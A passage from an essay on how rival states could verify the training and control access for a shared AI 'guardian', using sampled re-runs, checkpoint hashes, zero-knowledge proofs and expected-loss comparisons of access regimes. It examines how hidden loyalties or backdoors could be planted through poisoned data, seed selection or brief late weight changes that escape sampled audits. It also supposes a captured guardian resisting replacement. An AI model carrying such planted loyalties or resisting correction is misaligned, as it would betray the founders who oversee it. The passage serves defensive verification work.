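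One bit also gives outsiders little reason to believe a warning. If the American team reports that it is not satisfied, China may assume the Americans want to delay the launch. The American team could first show its evidence to the other teams inside the facility and let them repeat the experiment. If the Chinese, Indian and European teams then sent out the same verdict, the warning would be much more credible, though the public would still not know what the flaw was.

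Like METR's small group, the inspectors would miss things, and inside a sealed building they could not ask an outside expert about a strange result. The founders could reduce the problem by admitting larger teams with a wider range of skills, but each extra person could also leak information.

Outsiders would also lose the chance to examine the weights years later with better tools. The facility can partly make up for this by keeping every version of the guardian that it has tested, along with the machines needed to run them. Each founder should have a permanent right to send new inspectors to examine the old versions.

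## Checking the training record without publishing it

Even thorough testing in a sealed facility may not show inspectors where a set of weights came from. The inputs claim is that the project trained on the declared data and code, and the origin claim is that this training produced the guardian's weights. A party could repeat the whole training run, but this would cost as much as the original and might not settle either claim. Training starts from random weights, and *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs, points out that two honest runs with different random starts end in different, equally valid weights.

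A short stretch of a training run is easier to check than the whole run. A few steps of training from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, should give almost the same result every time. Inspectors can therefore re-run a sample of short stretches, provided the project saved the weights at the start and end of each one.

### Commit, pick, re-run, compare

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, built a method on this idea. Adapted for founders who distrust one another, it would go roughly like this:

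1. Before training, the builders publish commitments to the data, the code and the settings.
2. A public formula turns the hashes of the data into a random seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices in training, including the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data gives an unrelated seed. A builder therefore cannot pick a convenient starting point, or craft an example to have a particular effect at a particular moment.
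3. During training, the machines regularly save the weights and publish a hash of each saved copy, called a checkpoint.
4. Once the last hash is public, the parties choose segments at random. Each party commits to a secret number, then all of them reveal their numbers, and the total determines the choice. Nobody can predict it as long as one party picked its number randomly.
5. For each chosen segment, inspectors load the checkpoint at its start, compare it with the published hash, and repeat the training with the declared data and code.
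6. They compare the result with the checkpoint at the end of the segment.

Only hashes and verdicts need to leave the project. In the 2023 version, the verifier saw all the data and weights. Choi and colleagues suggested that later versions could run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The sealed facility would work as that cluster, and it could release only "match" or "no match" if the founders did not want even inspectors to read the files.

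Because re-running training takes so much computation, Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should be better at predicting the data declared for its segment. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter model, they tested 1% of the data in every segment, which added about 1.3% to the computation used for training. The test exposed checkpoints that no real training had produced. It cannot expose undeclared data, because the verifier does not know what text to test for.

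Re-running the right segment exposes undeclared data. But Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or a small direct change to the weights, and that either could be used to plant a backdoor. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody can commit to that data in advance. This is a serious gap because developers now do a lot of training this way.

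### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, adding the first 0.4 gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100, and the same happens with the second. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among many small processors, and different chips split them differently. An honest builder and an honest inspector can therefore end up with slightly different weights, as *OVIG* (2026), another re-running scheme, acknowledges. Comparing hashes is useless in that case, because even the smallest difference in the weights changes the whole hash.

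One solution is to accept a re-run if its result is within a set tolerance of the original. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the two final sets of weights and divide it by how far the weights moved during the segment. If they moved 10 units and the re-run ended 0.1 units away, the error is 1%. A strict limit will sometimes fail honest builders, while a loose one lets a saboteur make a small change undetected.

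The other solution is to control the arithmetic. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes software that makes every chip add in the same order, so that results match exactly. With it, training a one-billion-parameter model took 67% longer on an NVIDIA A100 chip and 374% longer on a weaker T4. The software worked only for models that fit on a single chip. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) instead uses higher-precision calculations and a record of how the machine rounded in doubtful cases. *Verde* reports that this method slowed training by 20% to 40% and produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

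The slowdown from exact repeatability has since shrunk, at least on identical hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put it at 1.6% to 8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. But they report that for one common way of splitting a very large model among chips, exact repeatability would reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%. Founders who want to repeat segments on both American and Chinese chips may have to accept a larger slowdown or use a tolerance.

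### Settling a dispute between two re-runs

If the American and Chinese teams re-run the same training with exact arithmetic and get different weights, at least one of them has made a mistake or cheated. A referee can find out which without repeating the training, using a procedure that Arun and colleagues adapted from older work on outsourced computing.

Say the run has a million steps. Each team sends the referee 100 hashes, one for every 10,000 steps, and the referee finds the first one on which they disagree. The teams repeat those 10,000 steps, sending a hash for every 100, and then repeat the disputed 100, sending a hash for each step. This leaves a single step that both teams began with the same weights and finished with different ones. They then compare hashes of each operation within that step, such as one multiplication of a table of numbers, to find the first that differs. The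 referee performs that operation and sees who was wrong.

This final calculation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model, and the two teams repeat only about 1% of the training to reach it. If at least one team is honest, the referee accepts its result, but if both cheat, the referee may accept a false one.

The procedure suits a guardian project mainly because the referee's task is so small. Every founder could do it on a simple machine that it trusts, so the founders would not need a neutral inspectorate to settle the dispute. But the procedure depends on exact arithmetic, because ordinary rounding differences would always make two honest teams disagree somewhere.

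### What a sample misses

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors re-run *k* of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share of segments falsified | 300 segments checked | 3,000 segments checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

Sampling is good at catching a builder who faked much of the run, but a saboteur who wants to plant a loyalty may need to falsify very little. If inspectors divide a million-step run into 10,000 segments of 100 steps and re-run 300 of them, they have a 3% chance of finding an alteration that fits into one segment. To have a 95% chance, they would have to re-run 9,500.

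A hundred steps might be enough, because a few hundred steps of retraining usually defeat the safeguards in present models. The end of the run is a particularly good place for an alteration because no later training can weaken it. Choi and colleagues also found that their low-compute memory test appears weaker near the end. The founders should therefore always re-run the last part and confirm that the delivered weights match the final checkpoint, but a saboteur who knew this could make the change a little earlier.

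Inspectors are more likely to catch the changes if they pick single steps instead of whole segments. Re-running a random 3% of all steps, the same amount of work as 300 segments, gives them a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the 100 altered steps (1 − 0.97^100). However, they need the weights from every step. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a million copies would take up 810,000 terabytes. Checking steps as the run proceeds and deleting old copies is more practical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that keeping the latest 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large datacentre.

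Liu and Sharma built a system of this kind in *Training Witnesses* (2026). After every update, it condenses the weights into a much smaller set of numbers, hashes them and adds the hash to a chain. The hash at the end of one update has to match the hash at the start of the next, so nobody can change the weights between updates unnoticed. The system also re-runs a random 1% of updates. On models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19% in the main tests.

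The chain covers the whole run, but inspectors re-run only a sample of the steps. If the builders use undeclared data in one step, the system still correctly fingerprints the resulting weights, and only re-running that step would show that it broke the rules. If inspectors re-run 1% of steps, they would catch a 100-step alteration 63% of the time and a single altered step 1% of the time. Liu and Sharma got this speed by relying on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine. They assume the trainer cannot tamper with that program, which I would not assume if the trainer were a state.

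Ruling out a brief alteration requires verifying every step, and the simplest way to do that is to repeat the whole training run. Choi and colleagues rejected this because a government that did it for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. A guardian project has only one run to check, so two rival founders could reasonably each repeat all of it. They could work on many segments at once, since each segment starts from its own checkpoint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. A guardian would cost far more, but states regularly spend billions on a single weapons programme.

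The founders would also want evidence from a source other than the builders' own machines. Devices that record network traffic could supply it, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one. Such devices would not reveal training on an undeclared cluster elsewhere, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that taps between servers cannot record traffic inside a server.

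### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that applying the declared procedure to the committed data produced the committed weights. The checker does not re-run the training or see the data or weights.

In simplified form, the builders write the calculation as a huge set of equations and commit to every intermediate number. They encode those numbers as a polynomial, an expression like 3*x*² + 2*x* + 5 but much longer. Changing even one number gives a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. The checker picks a point at random and asks for the value there, with proof that it fits the commitment. If *d* is a billion and there are 10^77 points to choose from, a false calculation has at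 most a 1 in 10^68 chance of passing. Even a calculation with only one false step in a million is therefore almost certain to fail, so these proofs are well suited to detecting a short late alteration.

These proofs take a lot of computation and memory to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are fast because they use short, approximate numbers, whereas many proofs use whole numbers 256 bits long. Producing a proof also requires accounting for every intermediate value, which takes far more memory than the model itself.

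The largest model for which anyone appears to have proved full training has 12 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 34,000 times as large. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) reports that proving each training step of the smaller model took 70.1 seconds and verifying the proof took 20 milliseconds. Proving time varies a lot with the type of network. For networks of about 10 million parameters, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports under a second per step, while *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports 22 minutes.

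Researchers have got much further with fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters, with training that changes only a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Xia and colleagues report that each step takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and combines the results into one proof of the whole run. A guardian project might therefore be able to prove its updates long before it could prove its original training. At four minutes a step, a 10,000-step update would take 28 days to prove on one chip, which is too slow for an emergency unless many chips could share the work.

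Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that using existing kinds of proof for the full training of a frontier model would multiply the cost by about 500,000, so a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. They propose a cheaper design in which the builders prove only randomly chosen numbers from randomly chosen training steps, and estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. They think a working prototype is about three years away and list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

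Much of that saving comes from sampling, so the audit can again miss small changes. If the auditor checks 4,605 numbers in a step, the chance of missing a change to 1% of that step's numbers is about 1 in 10^20. For a change to 0.01% of them, it is 63%. Both figures assume that the auditor picked the step where the change was made.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that existing proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which the checker has to know. Whoever checks the proof would therefore learn the project's efficient methods, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would hide the model's architecture.

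In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system meant to prove that a committed model gets a certain score on text that an auditor chooses after the commitment. They do not try to prove the training itself, which they consider impractical for large language models. The proof could support an audit for loyalty, but it would not show where the weights came from.

For now, re-running is the better choice for a guardian. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* reaches a similar conclusion for AI agreements in general. It tentatively prefers evaluating evidence on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

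### When the recipe itself is unfair

A perfect training record proves that the builders used the data and methods they declared, but those may have been unfair. Suppose one founder contributes 500 examples in which the guardian resolves an ambiguous satellite image in that founder's favour. The project commits to them along with everything else and trains on them exactly as declared, so every re-run matches. With the record, inspectors can confirm that they are reading the real data, but they miss some poisoned data even when they read it.

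Even with fair data, whoever controls the seed has some influence over the guardian. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the trainer adds a number of its own to the seed so that it can run several experiments. If 5% of seeds produced a guardian that favoured one founder in close cases, trying 30 seeds would give that founder a 79% chance of finding one. Thirty full training runs would be hard to afford or hide, but thirty attempts at a short final stage might not be.

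These schemes assume a single trainer. The founders could extend them by drawing the seed together, the way they pick segments, after everyone has committed to the data. No party could then search for a favourable seed or tailor its examples to a known order. The last party to reveal its number could still withhold it if it disliked the total, so the rules should treat a refusal as grounds for investigation. The project should also log every run it starts, because otherwise a party could abandon runs without explanation and keep drawing seeds until it got a result it liked.

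Choosing the data together is harder, because a party could add poisoned data or remove images of its own terrain. The founders could let rivals supply the images of each other's territory and require a majority to approve any deletion. For disputed cases, raters from each founder could score the guardian's answers separately, and the project could train on the median score. With five founders, one or two dishonest ones could not push the median outside the range of the honest scores, but three could.

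This would make open favouritism difficult, but an unfair guardian could still emerge in several ways. A few poisoned examples might work wherever they appeared in the training order. An outsider might alter public websites from which all the founders collect text. A majority of the founders could collude against the rest.

AI-generated data would be especially difficult to check. If one founder's model wrote most of the practice disputes, the other founders could choose among the disputes at random and still train the guardian on that model's slant. They would also need to see that model's training record, and the record of any model that had generated data for it.

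## Comparing access regimes with numbers

None of these checks rules out capture completely, and most of them give more people a chance to leak something. The founders therefore have to choose between regimes that are each bad in a different way. One way to compare them is to calculate each regime's expected loss by multiplying the chance of each bad outcome by the harm it would do, then adding up the results. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, recommends similar reasoning for open models: developers should use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to release weights, and nobody should promise to release them regardless of the risk.

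Here is an example with invented numbers. Capture does 100 units of harm, a leak does 30 and subversion does 50. A leak here means proliferation, whether through the project's disclosures or a theft. The founders are considering four regimes:

- Secrecy: only the builders see the data, the code and the weights.
- Inspectors without weights: the founders' inspectors read the data and code and query the guardian.
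- Enclave: the inspectors also study the weights inside a sealed facility.
- Full publication: anyone can download everything.

| Regime | Chance of capture | Chance of a leak | Chance of subversion | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 43 |
| Inspectors without weights | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Enclave | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Full publication | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 34 |

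For the enclave, the sum is 0.05 × 100 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × 50 = 5 + 4.5 + 2.5 = 12. Nearly all the loss under secrecy comes from capture, and most of the loss under publication comes from leaks. Admitting inspectors reduces the loss by 23 units, and letting them study the weights reduces it by another 8.

### When the ranking changes

The enclave has the lowest loss in this example partly because its chance of capture is so low. If that chance is *c*, its loss is 100*c* + 7, so publication, at 34, is better once *c* exceeds 0.27. The chance could be that high if one party had bribed or blackmailed most of the inspection teams, or if the facility's chips attested to one program while running another.

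If the chips were rigged, inspectors could still read the data and code, so the regime without weights would still have a loss of about 20. Its loss would be lower than the enclave's once *c* passed 0.13, and the founders would not need to publish. Corrupt inspectors would undermine both regimes, and publication might then be the best option left.

The 2% chance of capture assumed for publication is optimistic, because people who download the weights would use much the same tools as the inspectors, and current tools miss many hidden behaviours. With the other numbers fixed, publication beats the enclave only if its chance of capture is more than 25 percentage points below the enclave's. Having more people look with tools that miss the same behaviours might not lower it that much.

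The other threshold is for the harm of a leak, *H*. The enclave's loss is 7.5 + 0.15*H* and publication's is 7 + 0.9*H*, so publication is better when *H* is below about 0.7. A leak would then do less than a hundredth as much harm as capture, which would be plausible only if the guardian's capabilities were already widespread. Openness should be judged here by its marginal risk, and *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus on judging it that way.

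Good defences would also reduce *H*. Tse and colleagues point out that a capability too dangerous to release in one society can be acceptable in a more resilient one. A new guardian is still very unlikely to meet the condition, though an older version might if open models have caught up with it.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody has measured any of these chances, and the founders would be guessing at most of them. The exact figures matter less than which side of a threshold they fall on. For example, if the other numbers stay the same, the enclave ranks first whether its chance of capture is 1% or 12%.

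A more serious problem is that the sum treats the three dangers as separate. One rigged chip could both fake an audit and leak the weights. Capture and a leak together might do more harm than the sum of their separate harms, because a captured guardian could protect the thieves' copy. Suppose the combination adds 200 units of harm. If capture and leaks are independent in the enclave, there is a 0.75% chance of both, and the expected loss rises from 12 to 13.5. If every capture comes with a leak, the chance of both is 5%, and the expected loss rises to 22.

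Tse and colleagues warn of another kind of correlation in open models. When many applications depend on a few models, a flaw in one can make all of its applications fail together. A guardian that ran the same weights everywhere would have this weakness even if nobody published anything, because a smuggler who fooled it at one port could fool it the same way at every other port.

The table also covers only a single launch, but the guardian will need updates. If each update has an independent 5% chance of capture, the chance of at least one capture in ten updates is about 40%, the same as the table's figure for secrecy.

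Finally, averaging counts a 5% chance of losing 100 the same as a certain loss of 5. A state might reasonably reject that equivalence when the loss could be permanent. If the founders will not accept more than a 3% chance of capture, publication is the only regime in the table that qualifies, and its expected loss is nearly three times the enclave's. They might prefer to wait for better checks.

### What to open at each stage

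The founders can open the system in stages. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier proposals for releasing models in steps, from closed systems through hosted access to downloadable weights. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested releasing research papers and the general architecture first, then allowing queries, then releasing the weights once people understand the system's safety better.

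A developer can also widen access in stages. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave roughly 50 partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in early April so they could look for security flaws in their own software, and they found more than 10,000 serious ones. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

A guardian project would need a different order from the interviewee's, because its architecture might be worth stealing. The schedule below is based on how the harms of leaks and capture change over time.

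| Stage | Open to the public | Open to the founders' inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The specification, the access rules, and commitments to the data, code and settings | All data, code and methods, on site |
| Before activation | Hashes of the weights, and each team's verdict on each of the six claims | The weights and the training record, inside the sealed facility |
| Once in force | The log of updates, expired detection thresholds, and versions that outsiders have caught up with | Every new version before it takes over, and all the old ones |

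Before training, there are no weights to steal. A leak could still spread efficient methods or dangerous expert data, but no one could get a finished guardian from it. Preventing capture also costs little at this stage, because a party that spots an unfair clause or a poisoned file can have it removed before anyone has spent money on the training run. The founders should have their longest arguments at this stage, and they also have to install whatever will record the training.

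After training but before the guardian takes power, a leak of the weights does the most harm, because no guardian is in force to police a stolen copy. Inspection is also most useful then, because the founders can still scrap a captured guardian and train another. They should therefore give inspectors the deepest access at this stage and put the tightest limits on what leaves the building.

A leak probably does less harm after activation, provided the treaty lets the guardian act against copies of itself. But capture becomes much harder to undo, since a captured guardian might use its power to resist replacement. Detecting capture then helps less, because the parties may be unable to do much about it.

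Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a deeper inspection would reveal captures that routine checks miss in 4% of projects, but would raise the chance of a leak by 5 percentage points. Before activation, discovering a capture averts the full 100 units of harm and a leak causes 60, so on average the inspection prevents 4 units of harm and causes 3. After activation, discovery might avert only 25 units and a leak might cause 30, so the same inspection would prevent 1 unit and cause 1.5. Founders who put off their hardest questions until the guardian is running may therefore find that answering them is no longer worth the risk of a leak.

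An update takes the project back to the second stage, because the new version has not yet taken over. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or type of release. The same list would suit a guardian, and its founders could agree in advance which inspections to repeat after each kind of change.

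Somebody also has to decide when the project moves to the next stage. MAIAM gives regulators, not developers, control of its access tiers. A guardian's builders should not have that control either, because a saboteur among them could keep postponing the stage at which inspectors see the weights. Publication can't be reversed, so any founder could have the right to delay the release of weights or methods. That right would not let a single founder delay an inspection.

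### Founders who disagree about the harms

Founders will differ on whether they fear capture or leaks more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even for models too weak to be dangerous, whether the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks depends partly on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. The founders may not need to settle this difference, and they may never do so.

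A small state that could never recover from a captured guardian might put the harm of capture at 1,000. A larger state that worries more about terrorists and rivals might put the harm of a leak at 300. Both accept the rest of the example, including all the probabilities.

| Regime | Small state's expected loss | Large state's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 403 | 56.5 |
| Inspectors without weights | 155 | 47 |
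| Enclave | 57 | 52.5 |
| Full publication | 52 | 277 |

The small state would prefer publication and the large one would prefer inspectors without weights. Both rank the enclave second, and each estimates that it is only about 10% worse than its first choice. By the same estimates, publication would be more than five times as bad as the enclave for the large state, and inspection without weights would be almost three times as bad as the enclave for the small state. The enclave is therefore an easy compromise that doesn't require either state to change its mind about the harms.

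Founders who disagree about the numbers often don't need to compromise, because they would still choose the same regime. With the original numbers, the enclave is the best of the four regimes for any harm of a leak between about 0.7 and 190, so two founders' estimates of that harm could differ by a factor of more than 250 and both would still choose the enclave. Disagreements about the chance of capture are harder to set aside, but the founders can test some of them, for instance by planting loyalties in practice models and counting how many each team finds.

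The founders may also misreport their views. A state that hopes to capture the guardian would not count its own success as a harm, and it could exaggerate its fear of leaks to argue for secrecy. It would be safer to agree on the access regime before deciding who hosts the machines or supplies the training systems, when no founder knows whether it will be able to cheat.

If founders disagree about the future, they can agree on a rule instead of a regime. One might expect enclave hardware to remain untrustworthy while another expects it to improve quickly. Both could accept a rule under which inspectors receive the weights only after teams from every founder have tried and failed to break the enclave, because each would expect the rule to work in its favour.

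### The case for waiting

The founders could also decline to build a guardian for now. That has an expected loss too, for example from wars that a guardian might have prevented. If that loss is 30 on the same scale, inspectors or an enclave would be better than having no guardian, but secrecy and full publication would be worse.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would delay superintelligence for everyone. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the danger of human extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, monitor runs above 10^22, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 calculations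 to train, so the ban would almost certainly cover a guardian.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift it once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed on which methods would work for superintelligence. Other conditions might include strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. A guardian effort with good enough checks could be part of that project, though the proposal does not discuss guardians.

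Their main argument is that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that no government should accept such a risk. In other fields, such as nuclear power, regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The argument is weaker for a 5% chance of capture, because most people might survive under a captured guardian. But they might never be able to remove it, so a founder could reasonably consider 5% too high.

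Scher and colleagues also argue against letting development continue and pausing later, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. They add that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which requires more intrusive monitoring. The argument for pausing early applies strongly to a guardian, because someone could steal its weights once they exist.

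They concede that their treaty would give up useful AI, create some openings for authoritarian government, and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. Early in their illustrative path to the treaty, the two powers limit leaks by leaving weights and algorithms out of the confidential reports they exchange each year. The reports cover what their most consequential AI systems are for, what they can do and where they run.

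### The risks of delay

A ban on advanced AI faces the same commitment problem that a guardian is meant to solve, but has no guardian to enforce it. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

Research makes the ban harder to enforce each year. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. If that continued for five years, a cluster 1/243 the size could train an equally capable system. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, but a few researchers working on better algorithms are much harder to detect than a datacentre.

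*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the AI 2040 plan, compares the plan's managed slowdown with a nearly complete pause. It argues that the pause would increase the risk from covert projects, slow some of the more promising safety research, and probably be less stable politically because the economy would grow much more slowly. The plan treats covert projects as a smaller worry than poor regulation, but the reviewer is less sure that governments could suppress them.

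In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies more directly to the 10% argument. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately then increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

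If safety work reduces the danger over time, the best delay in years is

(1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if developers launch today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). Suppose *p* is 50%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining danger each year, the formula gives a delay of 9.4 years. If it removes 90% a year, 1.7 years is enough. If it removes only 1%, waiting achieves so little that the best delay is zero.

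These results depend on counting only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction, and Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work. He says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. A guardian that only enforced an arms treaty would not cure diseases, so most of the deaths that make delay so harmful in his model would happen with or without it. The harm from waiting for such a guardian would come mainly from war and the spread of dangerous technology.

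Bostrom's conclusion about when to pause applies better to a guardian. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is complete, when researchers can study it directly, and then to slow down as they run out of easier problems. He often finds it best to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years before using it. For a guardian, this would mean pausing between the end of training and activation, when inspectors would learn the most but a leak would do the most harm. A long pause makes sense only if the sealed facility can keep the weights secure throughout.

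Learning from earlier, weaker models is safer, but some of what inspectors learn will be out of date by the time they need it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this by assuming that safety knowledge loses a fixed share of its value with each step up in capability. If half the value survives each step, an eighth is left after three. Waiting for stronger models can make research more productive, but it leaves people less protected in the meantime. For a guardian, general skills such as running an enclave or settling a disputed re-run should keep their value better than a tool for reading one model's internal activity.

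A pause can also backfire. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. For example, a pause could push the work into less cooperative states or military programmes, or let chips and algorithms accumulate so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. Forethought raises this last risk against the AI 2040 plan, and recommends starting with whichever policy is easier to reverse. It would limit the growth of computing power at first, because governments can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that a faster explosion need not be more dangerous if people have learned more about alignment by the time it starts.

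States can decide to wait without agreeing on all this. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), pausing becomes a state's best response once the risk of catastrophe is above that state's own threshold, so two rivals with different thresholds can both pause out of self-interest. The same could be true of a guardian's founders, though a founder that expects to lose a war soon will have a much higher threshold than the rest.

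A sensible middle course for most founders would be to build the inspection system now and launch the guardian only once the inspections work well enough. Bostrom similarly finds that when tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, a policy that responds to the results is better than a fixed date. The founders could require their inspectors to find planted loyalties in practice models at an agreed rate. To be 95% confident that the inspectors catch at least 99% of such loyalties, they would need about 300 trials without a miss (0.99^300 is about 5%). The trials would have to include loyalties planted by the founders' own intelligence services, since the inspectors would later have to catch those same people.
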